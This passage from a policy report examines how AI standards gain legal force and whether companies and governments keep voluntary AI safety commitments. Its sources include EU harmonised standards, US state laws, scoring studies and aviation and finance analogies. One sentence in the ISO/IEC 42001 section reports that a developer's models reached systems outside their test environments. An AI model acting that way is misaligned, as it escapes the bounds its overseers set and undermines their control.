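2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards that explain how to meet those requirements.
3. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes drafts, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on them.
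4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks it against the law.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws.
6. From then on, authorities presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act, a standard needs the Commission's own review and citation as well as publication by CEN and CENELEC. A text that has passed all six steps is a harmonised standard in the full sense. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to prove that its own method works.

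In certain sectors, manufacturers may assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must pay an outside body. The AI Act adds a condition for products that are also high-risk AI systems, and EU lawmakers kept it when they amended the Act in 2026. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Common specifications are detailed rules that the Commission can write itself when standards are late or inadequate.

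#### Private texts in public law

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard was part of EU law, so the court could interpret it, although a private organisation had written it. An Irish builder had sued the supplier of crushed rock used under a youth centre in Dublin, after the rock swelled and cracked the building. The dispute depended partly on the harmonised standard for such materials. The court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not decide whether the rock was good enough under the contract of sale.

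Two campaigning organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused, citing copyright. They won access in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), where the Court ruled that people have an overriding interest in reading these standards because they form part of EU law. Anyone can now rely on the judgment when asking the Commission for a harmonised standard on AI, although the Court did not abolish copyright in standards.

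Both judgments strengthen the case for watching the committees. Experts from companies draft much of the text in JTC 21, and what they agree can become part of EU law without a vote in Parliament. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission described a January 2025 meeting with critics who had asked which transparency rules bind CEN and CENELEC and how varied the committee's experts were. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the matter on 27 November 2026, and her office announced the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). EU institutions generally answer the Ombudsman's requests but do not have to follow them.

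#### Late standards and a later law

The Commission sent its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. A draft that is well received in the round of national comments can now skip the final vote, and the committee will address the comments in the next version of the standard (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves months, but companies may have to follow a standard with known faults that have not yet been corrected.

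The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the *Official Journal*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it declares that "This standard changes everything", because EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires companies to have a quality management system. A company that follows the standard must still show separately that its product is accurate, secure and open to human oversight.

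The other standards are further behind. The draft on logging went out for national comment more than 15 months after that stage was due, according to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows a delay of about eight months for the draft on cybersecurity. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national bodies in the same month as the other two.

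| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage | Presumption of conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the *Official Journal* on 14 October 2026 | Yes |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent for national comment in May 2026 | No |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent for national comment on 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 | No |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent for national comment on 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 | No |
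| None | General-purpose AI models | No request from the Commission by October 2026 | No |

JTC 21 has also finished documents that do not help anyone comply with the high-risk rules. One is a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists among the committee's published work.

The European Union postponed high-risk duties under the Act partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, lists the late standards as one reason why complying with the Act had become harder than expected. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws is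 now 2 August 2028.

By postponing the duties, lawmakers made the law's timetable depend on how quickly private committees worked. Companies had reasonably complained that without standards they would have to guess what authorities would accept. But the requirements were already clear enough to start work on, and the Commission could have written common specifications after CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines.

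The new timetable is still tight. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the logging standard comes out on time in May 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, companies will have roughly three months to adapt before the duties begin.

#### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including the frontier models that are the main subject of summit texts. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

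No harmonised standard supports these rules, so the Commission relies on a code of practice drafted by independent experts. The code, which the Commission published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must, among other things, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

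Companies must obey the EU AI Act whether or not they sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while those that refuse must explain to the Commission how they comply by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. The European Parliament points out that, unlike those standards, the code cannot give a presumption of conformity.

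Officials and lawyers are starting to treat the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) much like legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses one commitment, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. Companies must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The report interprets the commitment by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as a court would interpret a statute, and produces a checklist.

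The original AI Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which was one way the code could have become a general legal duty. The 2026 amendments replaced the paragraph that allowed this. Under the new version, the Commission only assesses the code's adequacy and publishes the result.

### A British requirement, from code to European standard

Britain took a different route with its voluntary code on protecting AI systems from attack. The code requires companies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a security flaw and what the company will do about it. This requirement can be traced from one text to the next.

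In May 2024, the UK government published a draft of the code and a plan for a global standard in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* (2024). About 80% of respondents supported the approach. After the consultation, the government added a principle on the safe disposal of data and models and took the revised code to ETSI.

| Date | Text | What happened to the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | British code of practice | Provision 6.4: companies "shall implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy" |
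| April 2025 | ETSI technical specification TS 104 223 | ETSI took over the code's 13 principles, including the one on infrastructure that contains this requirement |
| 8 December 2025 | European standard EN 304 223 | Provision 5.2.2-4, with the same wording as the British code |
| 31 December 2025 | Estonian edition | Estonia adopted the European text as a national standard |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline in EN 304 223 | National standards bodies had to adopt the text and withdraw any standard that conflicted with it |

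The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" to mark "a requirement for the voluntary Code". A negotiator would read "shall" in a treaty as a legal duty, but here it means only that a company cannot claim to follow the code without meeting that requirement.

ETSI's own technical committee produced the April specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In December, ETSI adopted a European standard with the same title after a three-month approval procedure. CADE (2026), a civil society project, explains that this review by national standards organisations gives the standard a stronger status than the specification. The standard copies the British text so closely that its definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code".

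The September 2026 deadline applied to standards bodies, not to AI companies. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. The Commission has not cited the standard under the AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, for that Act. Britain also has no law making its code compulsory. The requirement therefore appears to be compulsory only for companies that have accepted it in a contract.

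Other laws will impose much the same duty on many AI products. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to have a policy for handling vulnerability reports. Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions will count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

Britain has also turned a requirement of this kind into law. In October 2018 it published a voluntary code on the security of connected consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers, which asked manufacturers to have a vulnerability disclosure policy. ETSI turned that code into a specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Parliament passed a law in 2022, and since 29 April 2024 manufacturers selling these devices in Britain have had to publish information on how to report security problems. The process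 took five and a half years. The AI code has gone through the same early stages in less than half that time, but ministers would still need to propose a law before it could become binding.

### Laws that hold companies to their own pledges

Some American states have used AI companies' promises to governments as a starting point for legislation. In Seoul in 2024, the companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and set their own risk thresholds. Most leading developers then published frameworks, so legislators could require a practice that already existed.

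California did this first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, sets thresholds, and protects its models from theft. It must then follow the framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it does not. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

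New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. The version the legislature passed in June would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
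| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for each violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

These laws specify what happens if a company breaks its promise, which the companies' pledges did not. But they do not create a common standard. A company in California still chooses its own thresholds, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company therefore takes on stricter legal duties than a careless one, which gives lawyers a reason to recommend vague frameworks.

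SB 53 requires each framework to describe the company's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company can currently satisfy this requirement by mentioning ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework. If ISO and IEC adopted a demanding standard for testing frontier models, a company would have to explain publicly how it approached that standard. California could then enforce any promise to follow the standard without passing a new law.

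The sums are small for companies of this size, and Congress could override both laws. The laws may still affect practice beyond the two states, since a developer will normally write one framework for a model it sells everywhere.

### Buyers, contracts and courts

A government can also make a standard compulsory for its suppliers without passing a general law. It writes the standard into a tender, and the winning company accepts it in the contract, so failing to comply is a breach of contract. A 1995 US law requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The WTO's Government Procurement Agreement, which covers a minority of WTO members, requires governments to base their technical specifications on international standards where these exist.

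In cybersecurity, government contracts turned technical guidance into a legal duty for thousands of companies, without Congress having to pass a law on the security of contractors' computers. NIST published guidance in 2015 on how contractors should protect sensitive government information on their own computers. The Pentagon made the guidance a contract term, and since November 2025 it has been phasing in a scheme under which contractors must show that they comply, some of them to an outside assessor.

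Imposing standards through government contracts depends on how much the supplier needs the customer. A small defence contractor will accept almost any security clause, but a frontier AI developer with hundreds of millions of private users may prefer to lose the contract. Governments may also use their buying power to seek fewer restrictions on a model, as the American memorandum on military AI showed.

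Private contracts can also make a standard binding. A bank that buys an AI service can require the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and to tell the bank if the certificate is lost. Insurers can set similar conditions. Such duties bind companies even in countries with no AI law, but normally only the parties to the contract can enforce them. Someone wrongly refused a loan by the bank's AI system would usually have to rely on other law.

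People who have no contract with an AI developer may still be able to sue it for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In Britain, the United States and other countries with similar legal systems, judges look at industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A developer that ignored a recognised testing standard would have to explain why, even if no law required it to follow the standard.

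But following a standard is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found the owners of two tugboats at fault after the tugs lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. An AI company could likewise be found at fault if it followed an old standard after better tests had become available.

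Legislators can give standards more weight in court. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes it easier to sue over defective software, including AI. Injured people do not have to prove negligence, and courts must presume that a product was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. Following a harmonised standard makes it easier for a company to show that its product met such requirements.

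A negligence claim requires an injured person and evidence of what caused the injury, and it usually takes several years. Negligence law is better suited to a medical system that misreads scans than to a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, where the damage could exceed any company's ability to pay.

### What the available standards would make compulsory

Each of these routes gives legal force to whatever the standard contains. The best-known candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. An auditor checks whether the organisation has an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, keeps records, audits itself and corrects what it finds. The organisation decides how much risk it will accept, and the certificate may cover only some of its activities.

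ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on what a model can do, so an auditor can issue the certificate without testing whether a model will help a user attack a power grid. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, and later disclosed that its models had reached systems outside their test environments. Because the standard sets no such limit, this does not prove that the auditor made a mistake. A government that made the standard compulsory would get better records and clearer responsibility, which are useful in an investigation, but it could not tell the public that certified models were safe.

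EN 18286 is closer to what a regulator needs because CEN and CENELEC wrote it around the duties in the AI Act. ISO's general guidance treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. But EN 18286 is also a management standard, written for high-risk uses such as recruitment, so it contains no method for testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

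The most detailed official text on general-purpose models is the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which also lets each company define the levels of risk it will accept. For high-risk systems, three years and five months passed between the Commission's request for standards and the first citation, which gives a standard legal effect. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the process took as long, the first would gain legal effect in mid-2030.

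## Are non-binding AI commitments kept?

Until standards for general-purpose models gain legal force, much depends on whether companies and governments keep voluntary promises. Companies have a mixed record. Most leading developers have published the safety policies they promised, but the policies are often vague, and there is little evidence of what happens inside the companies. Governments have set up institutes and run joint tests, but they have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable.

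Researchers mostly score companies' published documents, because outsiders can read a safety policy but cannot observe whether the company follows it. A careful company that publishes little can therefore score worse than a careless company with well-written policies.

### The White House pledges

The most detailed study concerns the pledges that companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divides the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outside experts red-team its models. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

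The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images (92%), though many earned these points only because they make no such content. They scored 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

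A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, which is different from a broken promise. Only one of the eight pledges required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose details of its security. Some points were also easy to earn. Every company got a point for joining a government consortium, and Meta got the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

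### One score worked by hand

The software company Palantir's score shows how much the results depend on the rubric. Palantir earned seven points for joining the consortium, describing what its products can do, listing suitable and unsuitable uses, and working on privacy, child protection and green energy. It earned none for testing models. Wang and colleagues gave it seven more points by default, three for protecting model weights and four for labelling audio and images, because it does not develop frontier models or generate such content.

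| Treatment of the seven default points | Calculation | Palantir's score |
|---|---|---|
| All count as kept | 14 ÷ 30 | 47% |
| Labelling counts as kept, model security as missed | 11 ÷ 30 | 37% |
| All seven questions left out | 7 ÷ 23 | 30% |
| All count as missed | 7 ÷ 30 | 23% |

Wang and colleagues report both of the top two scores in different parts of their paper. The decision whether to count questions that don't apply to a company also changes the average for model security across all 16 companies from 23% to 17%, and they report both figures. Leaving those questions out seems fairest, since a company can neither keep nor break a promise about something it does not make. The average for all companies barely changes when Palantir loses ten points, so the study is more reliable on the industry as a whole than on the ranking of companies in the middle.

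### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit and four signed later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 12 of the 20 with a framework in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, or 60%. A more generous count would include IBM, which has summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which has published a framework for AI on its devices, raising the rate to 70%.

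The other six companies on METR's list have published nothing of the kind. They include Mistral AI, which signed the Paris Call in November 2026, and the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that none of the three had kept the promise.

The companies that signed the Seoul text promised to do more than publish a document, however. In February 2025, just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories and found that ten had missed at least one part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−. The grades depend partly on the group's view of what a good framework contains.

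*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the quality of the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, marking each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

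The criteria behind these percentages come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the Seoul text, so a company could keep every Seoul promise and still score low. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores for defining acceptable risk are directly relevant to Seoul, where companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. All 12 companies scored below 25% on this, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

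Stelling and colleagues mention one case in which a company fell short of its framework. xAI had committed to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually describes a model and its test results. Auditors with access to companies could look for more cases, but vague promises would make their work difficult too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that companies first turn each commitment into controls, which are specific procedures that a reviewer can check. The auditors whom six companies are due to hire under the White House Accord will probably need similar controls.

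### How companies rewrote their promises

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. xAI's February 2025 framework committed it to letting outside teams test its safeguards. By August, xAI said only that it "may" show such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. It later removed the figure and the dates.

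*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of company frameworks. Of the 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to 48% if the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, trial version to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
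| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

Meta and Google DeepMind mostly added or strengthened commitments in these revisions, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI mostly loosened theirs. But the method weights every change equally, so a narrower reporting duty counts as much as a dropped promise to stop training. An AI model made by Anthropic did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

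Probably the most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3 of its policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. The company explained its reasons at length. The Seoul promise to stop in such cases made no exception for competitors' actions, so the new policy is hard to reconcile with it, even if Anthropic is right that a pause by one company would achieve little.

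Companies often don't clearly disclose such changes. Zhu traced eight revisions that came with some explanation and found that the companies failed to clearly identify 64% of the significant changes, including 70% of those that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. If a general mention of the type of commitment affected is enough, the overall figure drops to 30%. California began requiring companies to justify changes in January 2026. Later revisions were no clearer than earlier ones, but with only eight to compare, this is weak evidence about the law.

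### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 issued its Hiroshima code without a way to check whether companies followed it. In March 2024, G7 ministers promised to address this. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that they asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the code. The OECD launched the resulting reporting framework in February 2025 and publishes the answers organisations submit.

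Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 developers that pledged at the launch to take part in the framework. At least seven of them did, including Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, judging by the participants listed in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, 24 organisations reported in the first round. By May 2026 the total was only 25, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*.

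Assessments of the reports differ. The OECD concluded in September 2025 that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, but it relied on the organisations' own accounts. *Unmitigated?* cites a less favourable review from 2026, which found the answers general, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. It also warns that a company could describe its risk management without naming any of the risks it faces.

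The OECD released a second version on 28 May 2026, with a simpler form and different questions for companies that develop models and companies that use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to report. The OECD's list (2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but not Google, Anthropic or Meta, which can still report at any time. The new version was meant to attract smaller organisations, and much of the growth comes from them, including one preparatory school. The number of reports could therefore double without adding information about frontier models.

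The OECD states that taking part in its reporting framework does not amount to compliance with any other framework. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* argues that governments should make reporting compulsory, or require it from companies that want public contracts or funding. That would fix the low participation, but unless governments also asked for evidence, they would only get a larger number of general answers.

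### What governments delivered

Nobody seems to have scored governments on their AI safety promises as Wang and colleagues scored companies. The main promises about institutes, tests and standards are few enough to check one by one.

| Promise | What governments delivered | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States, April 2024: at least one joint test of a public model | A joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 with Singapore, by November 2024 | The wider network ran more tests in 2025 |
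| Leaders in Seoul, May 2024: a network of AI institutes | Ten members launched it in November 2024 | It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 |
| Ministers in Seoul, May 2024: proposals on risk thresholds by the next summit | No thresholds in the Paris summit statement | The Paris Call of 2026 contains none either |
| United States, May 2024: wider acceptance of the G7 code | A few months of diplomacy | The Trump administration criticised such codes in July 2025 |
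| UN members, September 2024: a global dialogue on AI governance | A first session in July 2026 | Governments have planned only one more |
| Britain and the United States, September 2025: joint work on measurement and standards | Little time to deliver anything | The United States suspended work in December 2025 |

Governments did well on promises to hold an event, set up an organisation or run a test, which a small group of willing officials can arrange, but badly on the promise to agree what level of risk should stop a release. Changes in US policy damaged two of the six promises, but the promise on risk thresholds was already hard to keep because ministers had committed to an answer that neither scientists nor companies had yet worked out.

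The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores G7 members on whether they keep their summit promises. Its latest report, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), assesses 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made at the summit. Each member gets +1 for keeping a promise, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against it. Average compliance across the 20 promises was 80%.

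Two of the 20 commitments concern AI, and both scored 88%. On the promise to keep funding programmes that help small companies adopt AI, six members got +1, while Japan and the United States got 0. The average is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, which the group converts to a percentage by adding one and halving the result, giving 87.5%. A government that has started work but finished nothing therefore gets 50%. If only full compliance counted, the score would be 75%.

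Neither AI promise concerned safety. The second was to use AI in energy systems and supply chains, so the high scores show that governments will pay for technology they already want. There was little else to score. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) noted that leaders hardly discussed the governance of the most advanced models.

Of the 20 promises, the closest in form to a diplomatic commitment on AI standards was the leaders' promise to develop a roadmap for markets in critical minerals based on agreed standards. It got the lowest score, 31%, and no member kept it fully. One case from another industry is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern in the table above.

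The G7 Research Group's figures on technology cover more years but only a small share of the promises. Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 70 technology promises in 2025, about two-thirds of them on AI. *G7 France* gives an average score of 83% by December 2025 for the six the group had assessed, and 74% for all 22 assessed over the years. A change of government can also lower a score quickly. The American score for promises from the 2024 summit, on all subjects, fell from 95% in the group's interim assessment to 75% in its final one. Trump returned to office between the two.

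### Would they have done it anyway?

Even a perfect score would not show that a promise had changed anyone's behaviour, because companies and governments tend to promise what they already plan to do. In the White House study, the seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the pledges. Every company also earned the point for describing its models' capabilities, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway.

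The Seoul commitments allow a better test because companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by a deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so days before the Seoul summit, so the promise cannot explain those three. The other nine companies published theirs afterwards. Four of them, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, did so in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit, though xAI's was still a draft. It is unlikely that all four would have chosen those days without the promise.

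The promise seems to have had less influence on what companies wrote. The three early frameworks average 29% on Stelling and colleagues' scale, and the nine later ones average 16%. Some of the later companies build less capable models and may have had less to say, but Meta and xAI are among the leading developers and scored only 21% and 16%. As a rough comparison, Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the agreement nor published a framework. This could mean that signing matters, or that companies that didn't want to publish chose not to sign.

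A commitment can also influence people who did not make it. Once several leading developers had a "safety framework", legislators in California and the drafters of the EU's code of practice used the idea as a common reference instead of negotiating a new one. Companies that signed in Seoul only for good publicity still helped to create a practice that became compulsory for some of them.

Published promises also give critics a text to quote. The Midas Project could grade companies because they had made a commitment with a date. Some evidence from another field suggests that this helps. Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit project, has scored technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and free expression since 2015. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of its index, based on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. The study found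 that the scores gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use for their own purposes, but this does not show whether the companies then behaved better.

In 1975 the Soviet Union and 34 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act, the best-known example from diplomacy of a non-binding commitment. It included promises on human rights. Campaigners in Moscow and Prague soon formed groups to hold their governments to these promises, and Western diplomats raised their cases at follow-up meetings. The authorities imprisoned many of the campaigners, so the text did not protect them at first, but it gave them and their supporters abroad a standard that the campaigners' own governments had accepted.

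Non-binding promises can also change behaviour more directly when they are specific. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea promised that by 1995 they would roughly halve the nutrients and some of the dangerous substances reaching it. Most managed this for phosphorus, which sewage works can remove, but not for nitrogen, much of which washes off farmland. The target had a number and a date, so ministers could not hide the failure, and they could see that farming was the main cause. The Seoul companies responded to their deadline, but they had no common limit on risk, so nobody can work out how far any of them has fallen short.

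## Could international AI standards be made binding?

Governments have made common rules work across borders in other industries, sometimes without a strict treaty. If a country neglects international aviation standards, its airlines can lose the right to fly abroad. Foreign banks may be reluctant to deal with a country that neglects the main recommendations on money laundering, even though no treaty requires countries to follow them. There is no comparable penalty yet for neglecting AI standards, and most of the companies it would restrain are based in the countries best placed to impose it.

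### How aviation standards bind

The Chicago Convention, a treaty of 1944, set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. In Article 37, states promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and they let ICAO adopt standards on subjects such as pilots' licences, aircraft safety and accident investigation. A standard gains force in these steps:

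1. ICAO's Council, a group of states that the full membership elects, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote.
2. The standard takes effect after a set period, normally at least three months, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval.
3. Each state changes its own rules to match. Under Article 38, a state that cannot or will not do so must notify ICAO of the difference.
4. ICAO passes the notice on to the other members.
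5. ICAO's auditors check whether each state is able to enforce the standards.
6. Other states may refuse to recognise a state's aircraft certificates and pilots' licences if its requirements fall below ICAO's minimum.

A state can depart from an ICAO standard without breaking the treaty if it reports the difference. A state that reports no difference is expected to comply, whereas an ISO standard commits only those who choose to use it. ICAO can also update its standards without asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty.

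ICAO itself cannot ground an aircraft. The system gets most of its force from the last step, because an airline cannot run international services if other countries reject its certificates. A scheduled airline also needs permission to enter foreign airspace.

In early 2015, for example, ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published a formal safety warning in June, and in December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting US services. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its international airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

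The auditors mainly examine governments rather than airlines. They look at a country's laws, how it trains its inspectors and how it issues licences, so a fairly small international staff can cover a large industry. However, the convention applies only to civil aircraft. Governments kept their military aircraft out of it, a gap that matters for AI.

### How finance manages without a treaty

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its 40 recommendations to governments include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, either as FATF members or through regional bodies.

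Officials from other countries carry out the FATF's checks, visiting a country to assess whether it has the right laws and whether those laws work in practice. If they find serious gaps, the country may go on the FATF's public "grey list" while it carries out an agreed plan to fix them. The FATF keeps a much shorter "black list" for the most dangerous cases and asks governments to protect their financial systems from the countries on it. Many banks fear fines or scandal at home, so they apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, even though the FATF does not ask them to.

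Researchers disagree about how much a listing reduces financial flows. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Matthew Collin and two colleagues found a smaller effect in data on bank payments. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. A 2017 study by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no general effect on international banking flows.

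The economic effect of a listing is hard to isolate because countries with weak financial controls often have other economic problems. The political effect is clearer. The political scientist Julia Morse found that countries listed by the FATF passed laws against financing terrorism sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Finance ministers evidently believe that a listing does economic harm, and that belief may be enough to make countries comply.

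The FATF has had less success with powerful countries. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible mark for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, but the FATF did not put the country on its grey list. Even if it had, few banks would have treated American customers as suspicious.

### What could play the same part for AI?

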